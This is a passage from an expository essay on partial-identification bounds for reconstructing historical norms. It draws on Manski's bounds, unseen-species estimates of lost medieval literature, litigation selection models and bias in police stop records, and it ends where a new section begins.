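Records from elsewhere can narrow the set without any claim about the direction of q. The usual tool is an instrumental variable, an observable feature that divides a population into groups assumed to have the same average outcome. Manski gives the example of patients treated by three doctors. Taken separately, the doctors' records place the chance of survival in [0.4, 0.7], [0.2, 0.6] and [0.5, 1]. If the chance is the same for all three groups of patients, it must lie in every interval, and therefore between 0.5 and 0.6. The narrowest interval, [0.4, 0.7], does not affect this result, because the position of the intervals matters as well as their width.

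Neighbouring parishes could serve the same purpose as the doctors. Suppose one parish court recorded the opinions of 80% of adults, and 60% of these endorsed the widow's rule, so support there was between 48% and 68%. Another parish court recorded the opinions of 50% of adults, and 20% of these endorsed the rule, so support there was between 10% and 60%. If support was the same in both parishes as in the town, it was between 48% and 60% in all three places.

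Unlike missing at random, the assumption of equal support can be refuted by the data. If 95% of the people recorded in a parish with 80% coverage had endorsed the norm, support there would have been between 76% and 96%. That interval doesn't overlap with the town's interval of 12% to 72%, so support could not have been equal in the two places. Overlapping intervals would not prove that support was equal, because the true values could still differ.

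The parishes' archives also have to differ in whose opinions they contain. If every court recorded only propertied men, in the same proportion and with the same opinions, all the intervals would be identical and intersecting them would not narrow the bounds. The most informative parish is one whose court recorded what women thought. But the court may have done so because women there owned more property or could sue in their own names. Either would probably have affected their opinions about widows' houses, making it less likely that the parish's support matched the town's. A difference in coverage caused by a change of clerk, or by a distant bishop's order to question every householder's wife, would be less of a problem.

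Manski and Pepper describe a related confusion. When researchers say that a variable "does not affect" an outcome, they may mean that changing it would leave each person's outcome the same, or that groups with different values of it have the same average outcome. Only equal averages justify intersecting the groups' bounds. A historian may show that moving a family across the parish boundary would not have changed anyone's views, but average views could still have differed between the parishes because different kinds of families lived in them.

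Exact equality is a strong assumption, and Manski and Pepper's monotone instrumental variable replaces it with an inequality. A historian would naturally use time as the instrument. She might assume that support for widows never fell during the seventeenth century, without assuming that it stayed constant. The lower bound for any year is then the highest of the lower bounds up to and including that year, and the upper bound is the lowest of the upper bounds from that year on. If the archive in the example dates from 1650 and better records survive from 1600 and 1700, the 1600 records can raise the lower bound for 1650 and the 1700 records can lower the upper bound.

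| Year | Records of that year alone | If support never fell | If support never changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1600 | 20–60% | 20–55% | 25–55% |
| 1650 | 12–72% | 20–55% | 25–55% |
| 1700 | 25–55% | 25–55% | 25–55% |

If support never fell, the lower bound for 1650 comes from 1600 and the upper bound from 1700. This assumption nearly halves the width of the set. It would have had no effect if both bounds had risen from one date to the next, because each date's own bounds would already have been the tightest available. Historians of the period would have to judge whether support ever fell. Legal rights have contracted before, and steady movement in one direction is not an obvious assumption for a century that includes a civil war.

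In *Monotone Instrumental Variables with an Application to the Returns to Schooling*, Manski and Pepper used wages reported by white men in a US survey of young people. They assumed that, for any given amount of schooling, men with higher scores on a military aptitude test would earn at least as much on average. That assumption alone did little to narrow the bounds, but combining it with monotone response and monotone selection made them fairly tight. Work by Blundell and colleagues, which Manski and Pepper cite, is a closer parallel to a biased archive because researchers observe wages only for people in work. Blundell and colleagues used a monotone instrument to bound the wages that the whole population could earn, including people without jobs.

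*Intersection Bounds* (2009) notes that the bounds from all these monotonicity assumptions have the same form as those from comparing doctors or parishes: the analyst always takes the highest of several lower bounds and the lowest of several upper ones. When few documents survive, each bound contains sampling error, and the highest lower bound tends to be too high by chance. Manski and Pepper warn that the estimated set therefore tends to be too narrow. They describe a correction, which a historian comparing a dozen thinly documented parishes would certainly need.

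### False entries

The analysis so far has treated the 30% as accurate, but clerks misheard people and sometimes falsified what they heard. *Identification and Robustness with Contaminated and Corrupted Data* (Horowitz and Manski, 1995) shows how to bound a quantity when some of the data are wrong and nobody knows which. The analyst has to supply λ, the largest share of entries that could be wrong.

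Suppose that up to 10% of the entries are false. True endorsement among the propertied men, recorded as 30%, could be as low as 20% if the clerk invented endorsements, or as high as 40% if he suppressed them. In general, if at most a share λ of the entries is false, the true share lies within λ of the recorded one. With q still unknown, the lower bound is 0.4 × 0.20 = 0.08 and the upper bound is 0.4 × 0.40 + 0.6 = 0.76, so the set widens from [0.12, 0.72] to [0.08, 0.76]. The change is modest because the errors affect only 40% of the town.

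The bounds are tighter if the errors were unrelated to what the men really thought, as when a clerk was merely careless. The reliable entries are then representative of all the propertied men. *Identification and Robustness in the Presence of Errors in Data* (Horowitz and Manski 1992), an earlier version of the work, gives the formula, which puts the true share between (0.30 − 0.10)/0.90 and 0.30/0.90, or 22% and 33%. For the whole town, the set is [0.089, 0.733]. A clerk who falsified entries to please the landlord doesn't meet this condition, so the wider set without this assumption is safer for a politically sensitive rule.

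A figure of 10% could come from a 1986 textbook on robust statistics, cited by Horowitz and Manski, which considers gross errors in 1 to 10% of routine data normal. But records of a disputed inheritance in a seventeenth-century court are not routine data. A historian could check the figure by comparing the clerk's book with a second copy of the same hearings, if one survives, though both copies may contain the same lies. The lower bound on the men's endorsement falls to zero when λ reaches 30%, and at 70% the archive no longer rules out any value, even for the men it covers.

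Horowitz and Manski argue that when errors in the data leave several values of a quantity possible, it is more natural to estimate bounds on the quantity than to pick one value inside them. They question the usual aim of robust estimation, which is to find a single estimate that such errors can't shift very far.

Under the three procedures, the assumptions about the town give these sets:

| Assumption | Every adult counts equally | The two groups have equal weight | Only the unrecorded decide |
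|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10% of entries false, nothing about the unrecorded | 8–76% | 10–70% | 0–100% |
| Entries correct, nothing about the unrecorded | 12–72% | 15–65% | 0–100% |
| Entries correct, unrecorded endorse at least as often | 30–72% | 30–65% | 30–100% |
| Entries correct, missing at random | 30% | 30% | 30% |

False entries also widen the bounds under the stronger assumptions. With an error rate of up to 10%, the missing-at-random assumption gives a range of 20% to 40% instead of a single value. Assuming instead that unrecorded people endorsed the rule at least as often as the propertied men truly did gives a range of 20% to 76%.

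### Credibility and simplicity

This arithmetic is simple, but it took decades to become a method. Frisch studied badly measured variables in 1934. In 1951 the mathematician Maurice Fréchet studied how the separate frequencies of two things limit how often they occur together. For example, if 60% of a town endorse one rule and 70% endorse another, between 30% and 60% endorse both. In 1953 the sociologists Duncan and Davis showed that group totals limit what subgroups could have done. If half of all voters backed a rule and 60% of voters were servants, between 17% and 83% of the servants backed it. Manski published his bounds for missing outcomes in 1989. In 1990 he applied the idea to treatments and instrumental variables, and James Robins had been working independently on the same problems.

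Manski summarised the trade-off in 2003 as the law of decreasing credibility: the more an analyst assumes, the less believable her conclusions become. In the town, anyone who believes that q is exactly 30% must also believe that it is at least 30%, so the exact claim can't be more credible than the weaker one. The law can't be used to rank assumptions that don't imply one another, such as "the unrecorded endorsed the rule at least as often" and "three parishes had the same support". Manski accepts that credibility is subjective, and notes that the Oxford English Dictionary defines "credible" by "believable" and "believable" by "credible".

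Manski calls ignoring the trade-off incredible certitude. One form is duelling certitudes, which are contradictory predictions that rest on different assumptions. Suppose one historian assumes that q is 30% and reports 30% support, while another assumes 80% and reports 60%. They may argue for years about whether there was majority support, although they agree about every document in the archive. Manski blames incentives, because journals reward strong new findings and the public wants definite recommendations. Koopmans and Olav Reiersøl had already warned economists in 1950 against choosing assumptions because they produce a single answer.

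Researchers can also get a precise answer by changing the question. Manski (2025), in *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty*, complains that economists often measure a policy's effect on a convenient subgroup when they can't determine its effect on the population that matters. He compares them to the drunk who looks for his key under the lamppost because the light is better there. A historian does the same if she sets out to learn what the town would have endorsed and ends up describing what its propertied men endorsed. Her account may be excellent history, as long as she doesn't present it as an answer to the original question.

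Others reach a single answer by appealing to Occam's razor. Milton Friedman defended this kind of choice in 1953, though he admitted that it was to some extent arbitrary. Manski observes that Friedman never considered giving predictions under every hypothesis not yet ruled out. Some philosophers also assumed that a scientist must either accept a hypothesis or reject it. Manski thinks a person making a decision needn't do either, because she can look for an action that does reasonably well whichever hypothesis is true.

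He also finds the word "simplicity" too vague to guide a choice, and the widow's rule supports his point. If everyone thought alike, q is 30% and the rule fails. But it is just as simple to assume that people followed their interests, with all the women endorsing the rule and all the men without property opposing it. Support is then 12 + 50 = 62%, a majority.

The philosopher Richard Swinburne makes the strongest claim for simplicity, that other things being equal, the simplest explanation is more likely to be true. Manski replies that simplicity and complexity coexist, since simple particles combine into planets and individual people into nations, and understanding the parts isn't enough to understand the whole. A more modest argument from machine learning is that a learner who prefers simple rules can expect to predict well. Manski allows that simplicity may be a well-defined and useful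 idea for algorithms but doubts that this extends to science in general. The argument is also of little use in the town, because such guarantees typically concern new cases from the same source as the old ones. A simple rule fitted to the propertied men's opinions might predict another propertied man's opinion very well but get his cook's opinion quite wrong.

### Whether wide bounds are useless

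The main complaint about worst-case bounds is that they are too wide to be useful. In 1954 the statisticians William Cochran, Frederick Mosteller and John Tukey examined the statistics of the Kinsey report on male sexual behaviour. They suggested a similar calculation of how wrong an estimate could be if nothing is known about the people who didn't answer. Cochran played the suggestion down in his 1977 textbook because the resulting values were too large to be useful.

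The complaint has some support in medicine and policy, where researchers usually want to know which of two treatments works better. Molinari shows that worst-case bounds on the difference between the treatments' average outcomes always include zero, so researchers can't tell from the data which is better without further assumptions. Similarly, the widow's rule can't establish a majority either way when the archive covers less than half the town.

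The usual reply is that the width measures how much the data leave undetermined, and the analyst should not hide it. A narrower interval from the same archive would rest on the same evidence plus an assumption. Starting from the wide set also gives people with opposed views something to agree on. A historian convinced that servants resented widows and one convinced that they sympathised can both accept [0.12, 0.72] and see that they disagree only about q. Molinari recommends adding assumptions one at a time and reporting how much each narrows the set, so that readers can stop at the last one they believe.

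This reply is convincing for [0.12, 0.72]. The archive rules out support below 12% and above 72%, which together make up 40% of the conceivable range, so the claim that the rule was practically unanimous is wrong. The reply is much less convincing for [0, 1], the set that results when only the unrecorded decide. The target is then q itself, which the archive does not identify at all. The width of the interval still correctly measures what the data do not show, but the historian could have written down the same interval without consulting the archive.

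Cochran's verdict is therefore right about [0, 1] as an answer. The interval is still useful as a warning, because it shows that any estimate of support among the unrecorded based on this archive alone comes entirely from assumptions. Even one outside source can narrow the interval. The magistrate's letter, if it were reliable, would place support among the unrecorded between 42% and 79%.

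## Lost texts and disputes that never reached court

The town's worst-case bounds depend on knowing that 60% of its adults are missing from the archive. For many records, nobody knows how much is missing. Suppose each manor in a county had a written custom that set out who got a house when the husband died. A hundred of these customs survive, and 30 of them let the widow keep the house. If another 40 have been lost, then between 30 and 70 of the original 140 let the widow keep the house, or 21% to 50%. If 100 have been lost, the range is 15% to 65%, and if there is no limit on how many have been lost, it is practically 0 to 100%.

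Ecologists have a method for estimating how many species they have missed, and researchers have applied it to lost books. Legal scholars have studied the disputes that people settle or drop before anyone decides them. Using either body of work to reconstruct a norm is an extrapolation.

### Counting lost works

An ecologist who counts butterflies for a season will see some species many times, some twice and some only once. If she saw many species once and few of them twice, she has probably missed a good number altogether. The statistician Anne Chao published an estimator based on this idea in 1984, now known as Chao1. For texts, let f1 be the number of works that survive in exactly one copy and f2 the number that survive in exactly two. Then

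number of lost works ≥ f1² / (2 × f2).

The full formula also multiplies the right-hand side by (n − 1)/n, where n is the number of surviving copies, but this makes little difference in a large collection. If 40 of the county's customs survive in one copy and 20 in two, at least 1,600/40 = 40 customs are lost.

The formula can be derived by assuming that the number of surviving copies of each work follows the same Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of rare, independent events, with mean λ. The numbers of works with no copies, one copy and two copies are then in the proportions 1 : λ : λ²/2. The county has twice as many customs with one copy as with two, so λ must be 1, and there should be as many customs with no copies as with one, which is 40.

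Some works were more likely to survive than others. Monks might make ten copies of an abbey's custom, while a small manor had only one copy of its own. Rarely copied works are then especially common among the lost ones, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality shows that the expected loss is larger than the formula gives, so Chao1 is a lower bound. According to *Forgotten Books* (Kestemont, Karsdorp and colleagues, 2022), the bound is close to the true value when the lost works and the works known from one copy had, on average, the same chance of turning up today. This holds however much the popular works differ from one another.

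To rule out a norm, a historian needs an upper limit on the number of lost customs as well as a lower bound. If exactly 40 customs are lost, at most 70 of 140 favoured the widow, which is half. With 41 lost, the total could have been 71 of 141, a majority. A historian who treats the lower bound of 40 as an estimate of the loss would therefore rule out a majority that is still possible under the formula. The upper limit has to come from another source, such as a tax list that names every manor in the county.

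### Medieval romances in six languages

Kestemont and colleagues applied Chao1 to heroic and chivalric stories, such as those about King Arthur, in six medieval languages. They treated each story as a species and each handwritten document containing it as a sighting. They found 799 stories in 3,648 documents, and estimated that there were once about 1,170 stories and 40,614 documents. The second figure comes from a related formula for how many more documents people would have to find before every lost story turned up.

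| Language | Surviving works | In one copy | In two copies | Share of works surviving | Share of documents surviving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 69 | 42 | 8 | 38.6% | 4.9% |
| Dutch | 75 | 45 | 13 | 49.2% | 7.5% |
| French | 222 | 90 | 21 | 53.5% | 5.4% |
| Icelandic | 117 | 44 | 28 | 77.3% | 16.9% |
| German | 128 | 36 | 19 | 79.0% | 14.5% |
| Irish | 188 | 69 | 54 | 81.0% | 19.2% |
| All six | 799 | 326 | 143 | 68.3% | 9.0% |

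Because Chao1 gives a minimum for the losses, these survival rates are maximums. They also have considerable sampling error. For English works, the calculation depends on eight works that survive in two copies, so the 95% interval is wide, from about 23% to 57%.

The pooled figure is probably too optimistic. Adding up the losses implied by the six separate rates gives about 490 lost works, whereas pooling the six languages gives about 370. Pooling mixes traditions that survived well with traditions that survived badly, and Chao1 understates the loss when some works had a better chance of surviving than others. The sum implies a survival rate of about 62% instead of 68%, though chance may account for part of the difference. A historian with customs from several counties should likewise apply the formula to each county before adding up the results, provided each county has enough customs for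 a meaningful estimate.

The document figures have some independent support. Book historians had checked medieval library catalogues against surviving books and estimated that about 7% of manuscripts survive, and about 20% of the more luxurious ones. The 7% is close to the 9% that Kestemont and colleagues calculated from different evidence. But the catalogues come from protected collections, and cataloguers often left out cheaper books. Other estimators also gave lower survival rates than Chao1 for some languages. For French works, an estimator that Egghe and Proot designed for printed books gave 37%, compared with 53.5% from Chao1.

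*Estimating the Loss of Medieval Literature with an Unseen Species Model* (Kestemont and Karsdorp, 2020), an earlier study of the Dutch stories, tested three estimators on artificial literatures of 250 works after deleting between 5% and 95% of the documents at random. Chao1 was the most conservative of the three. Random deletion is a reasonable imitation of loss to damp or fire. But historians of norms have most reason to fear deliberate destruction, such as a bishop burning every copy of a heretical book, and random deletion does not imitate that.

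The estimate also depends on which texts are included. The low English figure leaves out stories that people in England wrote in Anglo-Norman, a variety of French. When Kestemont and colleagues added these, the survival rate for works rose from 38.6% to 51.6%. Researchers must also judge what counts as a single work, because medieval authors often reworked older stories and some tales circulated both separately and as parts of a cycle.

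Kestemont and colleagues suggest that some literatures lost fewer works because their copies were spread more evenly. In French, a few stories had very many copies and many others had hardly any, so each lost manuscript was more likely to be the last copy of a work. Irish and Icelandic copies were distributed more evenly, a pattern they compare to the diversity of species on islands. Scientific American's *How Much Medieval Literature Has Been Lost?* points out that mainland Germany also preserved most of its stories, so isolation can't be the whole explanation. The effect of uneven copying is easier to accept, and it would also bias which legal texts survive. If every court owned the official code and only two copies of a dissenting tract existed, the same rate of destruction would leave the code intact and probably erase the tract.

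Chao1 therefore helps estimate how many texts were lost, but not what they contained. Assuming that the lost customs treated widows as the surviving ones did would repeat the missing-at-random assumption, which is least convincing when the people who paid for copies also stood to gain or lose from the rule.

### Works nobody wrote

A more basic limit is that the method estimates only how many written works have been lost, so it can't count works that people never wrote because they had no schooling or were forbidden to write. Suppose the women of the county would have written treatises on inheritance if they had been free to do so. Whether they would have written five or 500, f1 would still be 40, f2 would still be 20, and the formula would still give 40 lost works. The method also misses stories and customs that people passed on only by word of mouth, which is why Kestemont and colleagues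 restrict their claims to written literature.

In the county, the tax list can fill part of this gap. If it names 400 manors, 300 of them have no surviving custom, either because the document perished or because nobody wrote one. Between 30 and 330 of the 400 manors (7.5% to 82.5%) could then have favoured the widow. The historian no longer needs Chao1, because she can count manors directly. For the same reason, weighting people is usually better than weighting texts when reconstructing a norm. A historian may be able to learn from a parish register how many women lived in the town, but she cannot learn from any document how many books they would have written under a fair procedure, because that number depends on how much schooling and leisure the imagined procedure would have given them.

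### How settlement selects cases

Court records are also incomplete because most disputes never produce a judgment. George Priest and Benjamin Klein analysed this in *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (1984). *The Selection of Disputes at Forty* (Klerman and Lee, 2025) sets out Priest and Klein's model and reviews four decades of work on it.

Applied to the widow's rule, the model works as follows. Suppose a widow keeps the house if she worked on the holding for at least ten years. Disputes lie along a line according to how many years the court would credit her with. Both sides know where the court draws the limit, but each has to estimate the number of years and may be wrong. They go to trial if

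P_p − P_d > (C − S)/J,

where P_p is the claimant's estimate of the chance that she will win, P_d is the defendant's estimate of the same chance, C is the two sides' combined cost of a trial, S is their combined cost of settling, and J is the amount at stake.

Suppose the house is worth £100, a trial costs each side £5, and settling costs nothing. A widow who expects the court to credit her with exactly ten years gives herself a 50% chance. The heir expects eight years, and if estimates typically err by about two years, he puts her chance at 16%. She will not accept less than £45 and he will not offer more than £21, so they go to court. If both estimates were four years lower, she would put her chance at about 2% and he would put it at 0.1%. They would still disagree by two years, but their estimates of her chance would be so close that a trial wouldn't be worth its cost. She would take a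 token payment or give up. A widow with thirty years' work gets the house without a trial because both sides are nearly certain she would win.

Judges therefore mostly see disputes near the limit. As the parties get better at predicting outcomes, the disputes that reach trial fall closer to ten years, with about as many above the limit as below it, and the widows' win rate approaches 50%. If the court lowered the limit to five years, trials would cluster around five years instead, and widows would still win about half. Priest and Klein concluded that win rates contain no information about the legal standard. They made an exception for unequal stakes, because the side with more to lose settles its doubtful cases and so tends to win the ones that go to trial.

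Several parts of this argument have not held up well. Judges end many cases without a trial, so the US trial rate of about 1% does not mean that 99% of disputes settle, as Priest and Klein inferred. A settlement rate that high would have put real disputes close to the 50% limit. Klerman and Lee report that a better estimate of the settlement rate is about two-thirds in the United States and often 20% or less elsewhere. Other economists modelled what each side knows. Hylton (1993) predicted that claimants would win less than half the time where defendants are better informed and more than half where claimants are. Shavell (1996) showed that any win rate is possible under a model of this type. Nearly all the models still support Priest and Klein's conclusion that decided disputes are not a random sample of all disputes.

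### Evidence from settled cases

Testing that claim usually requires knowing how settled cases would have ended, which settlement conceals. Thirteenth-century England is a rare exception. Victims and their relatives prosecuted most crimes themselves, and they could accept money to stop. For part of the century, royal judges ignored these settlements and asked the jury for a verdict. Jurors were local people who were expected to know the facts already, so they could give a verdict without the prosecutor's help.

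Klerman (2012) translates one such case in *The Selection of Thirteenth-Century Disputes for Litigation*. John son of Benedict accused Ivo Quarel and others of wounding and imprisoning him, then told the court he did not want to prosecute. The jurors reported that the parties had settled, and that Ivo had struck John with a hatchet when John challenged him over illegal fishing, dragged him through a window and framed him as a thief. Ivo had to promise the king forty marks. If the court had respected the settlement, its roll would have shown only a withdrawn accusation.

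Juries found the defendant guilty as charged in 82% of settled cases but in only 37% of those that the prosecutor pursued to trial. A historian who relied on the contested trials would have badly underestimated how many of the accused men were guilty. The result fits Priest and Klein's prediction for unequal stakes, because a convicted man paid a large fine to the king and the prosecutor received none of it. It fits Hylton's theory equally well, since defendants presumably knew better than anyone whether they were guilty.

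Many entries in the rolls lack a verdict or do not show whether the parties settled. The difference would vanish under some assumptions about these entries, but Klerman argues that those assumptions are implausible. Jurors may also have treated a settlement as a sign of guilt, which would exaggerate the difference.

Modern evidence is mixed on whether disputes that go to trial differ from those that settle. David Studdert and Michelle Mello asked experts to review the files of settled and tried medical malpractice claims, in a study that Klerman and Lee consider perhaps the best test. Claims that involved a medical error went to trial 10% of the time, compared with 23% for claims without one. But Helland, Klerman and Lee found in *Maybe there Is No Bias in the Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (2018) that settlements and court awards in New York were remarkably similar in average size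 and distribution. They suggest that selection there may have been small or absent. The strength of selection seems to vary with the court and the type of dispute, so a historian can't apply a correction from one setting to another.

### Bounds on undecided disputes

Suppose that 1,000 widows each dispute a house with an heir, a court decides 50 of the disputes, and the widows win 20 of them. Their win rate in court is 40%, but the share of all 1,000 disputes that widows would have won in court could be anywhere from 20/1,000, if they would have lost the other 950, to 970/1,000, if they would have won them all. The identified set is therefore [0.02, 0.97].

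Priest and Klein's 50% prediction does not narrow this set, because if widows win about half of the tried cases whatever the other 950 look like, the tried cases contain almost no information about the rest. An assumption about which side knows more is more useful. Suppose heirs know the strength of their own cases and settle those they expect to lose. The settled disputes are then at least as favourable to widows as the tried ones, so widows would have won at least 40% of them. If all 950 were settled, the set narrows to [0.40, 0.97].

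But some of the 950 widows may have given up without receiving anything, and those widows probably had weaker claims. In Klerman's medieval data, juries declared the defendant innocent in 74% of the cases that prosecutors dropped without a settlement. If 600 of the widows settled and 350 gave up, the assumption about settlements guarantees only 240 further wins, and the set becomes [0.26, 0.97]. It is therefore useful for the historian to find out how undecided disputes ended, even when she can't find out who was right.

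A full model can produce a single number. Suppose the strength of the 1,000 claims follows a bell curve and the 50 disputes closest to the legal limit go to trial. If the widows win 40% of those trials, claims must become noticeably rarer towards the widows' side of that narrow band. On a bell curve this happens only well away from the centre, so most of the claims must lie far on the losing side. The widows would have won only about 5% of all 1,000 disputes.

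This answer depends almost entirely on the bell curve. If there had instead been a small group of hopeless claims and a large group of overwhelming ones, with the same 50 disputes in between, the court would have seen the same trials, but widows could have won 90% of all disputes. Realistic models also need assumptions about how accurately each side predicts, how much a trial costs relative to the stakes, and whether the two sides always settle when settling would benefit both. Joel Waldfogel estimated a model of this kind in *The Selection Hypothesis and the Relationship between Trial and Plaintiff Victory*, using differences between judges to infer the legal standard, the accuracy of the parties and the difference in their stakes. A historian with 50 judgments from one court has much less data.

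### Changes in the win rate

Win rates may be more informative about change than about levels. Klerman and Lee (2014) argue in *Inferences from Litigated Cases* that selection is only partial, because people misjudge their chances and some clear cases reach trial. If the court lowers its limit from ten years' work to five, some widows with eight years will still end up in court, and they will now win. Klerman and Lee find that, under a wide range of plausible assumptions, the win rate rises when the law becomes sufficiently more favourable to claimants, and that samples of reasonable size can reveal the rise. Changes in the amount a winner receives do not affect the win rate predictably.

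A little direct evidence suggests that selection is only partial. Peter Siegelman and John Donohue expected weaker employment discrimination claims to reach court in recessions, when dismissed workers have more trouble finding another job. Claimants did win less often in recessions, which should not happen if selection erases every difference in the quality of claims.

The same finding gives historians a reason for caution, since the win rate fell because different people were suing, without any change in the law. Lahav and Siegelman, in *The Curious Incident of the Falling Win Rate*, studied a much larger fall in American federal courts, where claimants' win rate dropped from 70% to 30% in the ten years from 1985. They attribute up to about 60% of the fall to a change in the kinds of cases the courts received. Gelbach (2016) considers Klerman and Lee's case for using such data too optimistic.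 A lasting change in a seventeenth-century court's win rate is a good reason to look for a change in the law, but a historian would also want to check that the types of claims and claimants had stayed about the same.

### Bounding the effect of a new rule

*Locking the Doors to Discovery* (Gelbach 2012) shows how to bound the effect of a legal change even when the change alters who goes to court. In American federal courts, a defendant can ask the judge to dismiss a claim before discovery, the stage at which each side can demand evidence from the other. In *Twombly* (2007) and *Iqbal* (2009), the Supreme Court required claimants to state more detailed facts at the outset. Researchers had compared how often judges granted these requests before and after the two decisions, and many concluded that little had changed.

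One of Gelbach's invented examples shows why this comparison can mislead. In 40 cases, the defendant asks for dismissal under either rule, and judges dismiss 20 of them under the old rule and 28 under the new, stricter one. The new rule also makes claimants abandon ten cases in which the defendant would have asked for dismissal under the old rule, successfully in five. It also leads defendants to make 30 new requests, of which judges grant seven. Judges thus grant 25 of 50 requests under the old rule and 35 of 70 under the new one. The grant rate stays at 50%, although the new rule caused 15 dismissals, eight in the first 40 cases and seven from the new requests.

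Gelbach's bound uses the number of dismissals instead of the rate. The increase in that number equals the dismissals that the new rule caused, minus the dismissals that no longer occur because the claimant has dropped or settled the case. The amount subtracted can't be negative, so the increase is never larger than the number of dismissals the rule caused. Dividing the increase by the number of requests under the new rule gives a lower bound on the share of those cases in which the change harmed the claimant. In the example, the bound is (35 − 25)/70, or 14%, and the true share is 15/70, or 21%.

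The real figures have the same pattern. In a broad group of cases that excluded discrimination, civil rights and financial disputes, requests for dismissal rose from 1,241 to 1,968 between two nine-month periods, while the defendant's success rate rose only from 55.2% to 56.3%. That implies about 685 successful requests in the first period and 1,108 in the second. The increase of 423 is 21.5% of the 1,968 requests in the second period, so the new rule harmed the claimant in at least that share of those cases. The corresponding minimums were 15.4% for employment discrimination and 18.1% for civil rights.

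These bounds require no assumption about how claims would have divided between the courtroom and settlement, but they do depend on the Supreme Court having caused the rise in requests for dismissal. If defendants asked for dismissal more often for other reasons, or if the number of underlying disputes grew, the minimums are too high. Gelbach left out financial cases because the financial crisis had produced a wave of them. *The Effects of Twombly and Iqbal* still describes the overall evidence as inconclusive and notes that studies of final dismissals found no statistically significant change in the rate at which judges granted them, although Gelbach's example shows that a stable rate is compatible with a large effect.

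The method could also work for older courts whose rolls list failed claims. For example, if a manor court began to demand written proof of marriage, a historian could compare how many widows it turned away before and after the change, provided that the number of deaths and disputes stayed about the same.

### Reading a norm off case law

If the historian learned how the court would have decided all 1,000 disputes, she would know how judges applied the existing law. She would still need an assumption or another source to infer what share of townspeople would have endorsed that law under a fair procedure.

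Judgments are still good evidence of what the rule was, especially when judges gave reasons. But readers can mistake disagreement about difficult cases for disagreement about the rule. If most trials concern widows with nine to eleven years' work, a reader of the rolls will find closely argued decisions and a win rate near one half, and may conclude that the town was divided over whether widows should keep their houses. Perhaps no heir ever took a widow to court after a thirty-year marriage because nobody doubted that she should keep her house.

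A complete absence of cases is even harder to interpret. Heirs may have respected the widow's right so consistently that no woman needed to sue, or widows may have been too poor or too frightened to try. The court rolls would be identical in both cases. Wills, leases and tax lists could distinguish these explanations by showing who lived in the houses.

Priest and Klein's model starts with people who already have a dispute, so it doesn't cover those who never raised one. Suppose that besides the 1,000 widows, another 500 had a claim but kept quiet. The share of all potential claims that would have succeeded then lies between 1.3% (20/1,500) and 98% (1,470/1,500). These 500 widows resemble would-be authors who never wrote their books, except that a burial register might help the historian count them.

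Historians should be wary of estimating from the law alone how many people never took their disputes to court. For thirteenth-century England, this would greatly overstate the number of such women. *Female Prosecutors in Thirteenth-Century England* describes attempts to restrict women's right to prosecute through law, custom and even Magna Carta. It finds that women nevertheless brought more than a third of all private prosecutions, including nearly two-thirds of those for homicide. They obtained settlements more often than men did, and favourable verdicts about as often.

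## Police stop records and bounds on discrimination

Police officers largely choose their own cases, unlike a medieval clerk, who recorded disputes that other people had brought to court. An officer who watches someone and lets him pass usually writes nothing down, so police files contain only the people whom officers decided to stop. If racial bias affected those decisions, a researcher looking for discrimination has to rely on records written by the officers suspected of it.

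Knox and colleagues worked out what biased police stop records can still show about racial discrimination in the use of force. They asked how each encounter, meaning any occasion when an officer sees a civilian, would have gone if the civilian had been of another race.

### Why recorded stops are not comparable

Suppose officers see 1,000 minority civilians and 1,000 white civilians in otherwise identical circumstances. In each group, 100 people are committing assault, 100 are jaywalking and the rest are doing nothing unusual. Officers stop everyone who is committing assault, but only the minority jaywalkers. They use force in 30% of stops for assault and 10% of stops for jaywalking, regardless of race.

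| | Minority civilians | White civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Stops for assault | 100, with force in 30 | 100, with force in 30 |
| Stops for jaywalking | 100, with force in 10 | none |
| Share of recorded stops with force | 20% | 30% |

Ten minority civilians suffered force in stops that would not have happened if they had been white, and no white civilian suffered force because of race. But a researcher who compares the two rates will conclude that officers treat white civilians more harshly, by 10 percentage points.

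Knox and colleagues explain the error by sorting encounters into groups by what the officer would have done with a civilian of each race. Statisticians call these groups principal strata.

| | Officer would stop a white civilian | Officer would not stop a white civilian |
|---|---|---|
| **Officer would stop a minority civilian** | Always-stop (assault) | Anti-minority stop (jaywalking) |
| **Officer would not stop a minority civilian** | Anti-white stop (probably rare) | Never-stop (nothing unusual) |

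The files don't show which group a particular stop belongs to, because they record only what the officer did with the person who was actually there. Recorded minority stops are a mixture of always-stops and anti-minority stops, while recorded white stops are all always-stops, apart from any anti-white ones. The plain comparison therefore measures a mixture of serious and trivial minority stops against serious white stops.

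Researchers usually control for differences between groups, for example by comparing stops in the same precinct at the same time of day. This would work in the example if the files gave the true offence. But real officers also act on suspicion or a sense of threat, which they may not write down, and they have legal reasons to slant their accounts. Knox and colleagues show that the plain comparison understates discrimination even if officers meet minority and white civilians in comparable circumstances, because the bias enters afterwards, when officers decide whom to stop.

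### Four assumptions

Their correction starts from four assumptions. Assumption 1 is that officers use force only in stops they record. This is more plausible for shootings than for shoves, although New York officers had to report the type of force after each stop.

Assumption 2 is that officers never stop a white civilian in circumstances where they would let a minority civilian pass. It would fail if, for example, officers assumed that white people in a mostly Black neighbourhood had come to buy drugs and stopped them for that reason. Knox and colleagues repeated their analysis without stops for suspected drug deals and got similar results.

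Under Assumption 3, for civilians of the same race, officers are on average at least as likely to use force in always-stop encounters, where the conduct is serious enough to get anyone stopped, as in anti-minority stops.

Assumption 4 is the most demanding. It requires that, among encounters with the same recorded details, a civilian's race is as good as random, so that officers meet minority and white civilians in equivalent circumstances. Heavier policing of minority neighbourhoods would violate this unless the researcher adjusted for neighbourhood. Nobody can test the assumption without data on people who weren't stopped, and Knox and colleagues do not claim it is true. They adopt it because other studies of such records also need it, and because without it the range of possible effects is too wide to be informative.

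### The effect on recorded minority stops

Let ρ be the share of recorded minority stops that officers would not have made if the civilian had been white. For the people in those stops and the others in the minority files,

true effect = observed difference + ρ × rate of force in white stops.

If the minority civilians in the files had been white, officers would have stopped only a share 1 − ρ of them. By Assumptions 2 and 4, officers would have used force on these people at the rate found in white stops, and by Assumption 1, they would have used no force on the remaining share ρ. The overall rate of force would therefore have been (1 − ρ) × the white rate. Subtracting this from the actual minority rate gives the formula, without using Assumption 3.

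In the example, ρ is 0.5, so the true effect is −10 + 0.5 × 30 = 5 percentage points. This equals the ten uses of force against jaywalkers divided by the 200 minority stops. The plain comparison is too low by ρ times the white rate, so it understates discrimination whenever officers make some anti-minority stops and sometimes use force on white civilians.

### The effect over all stops

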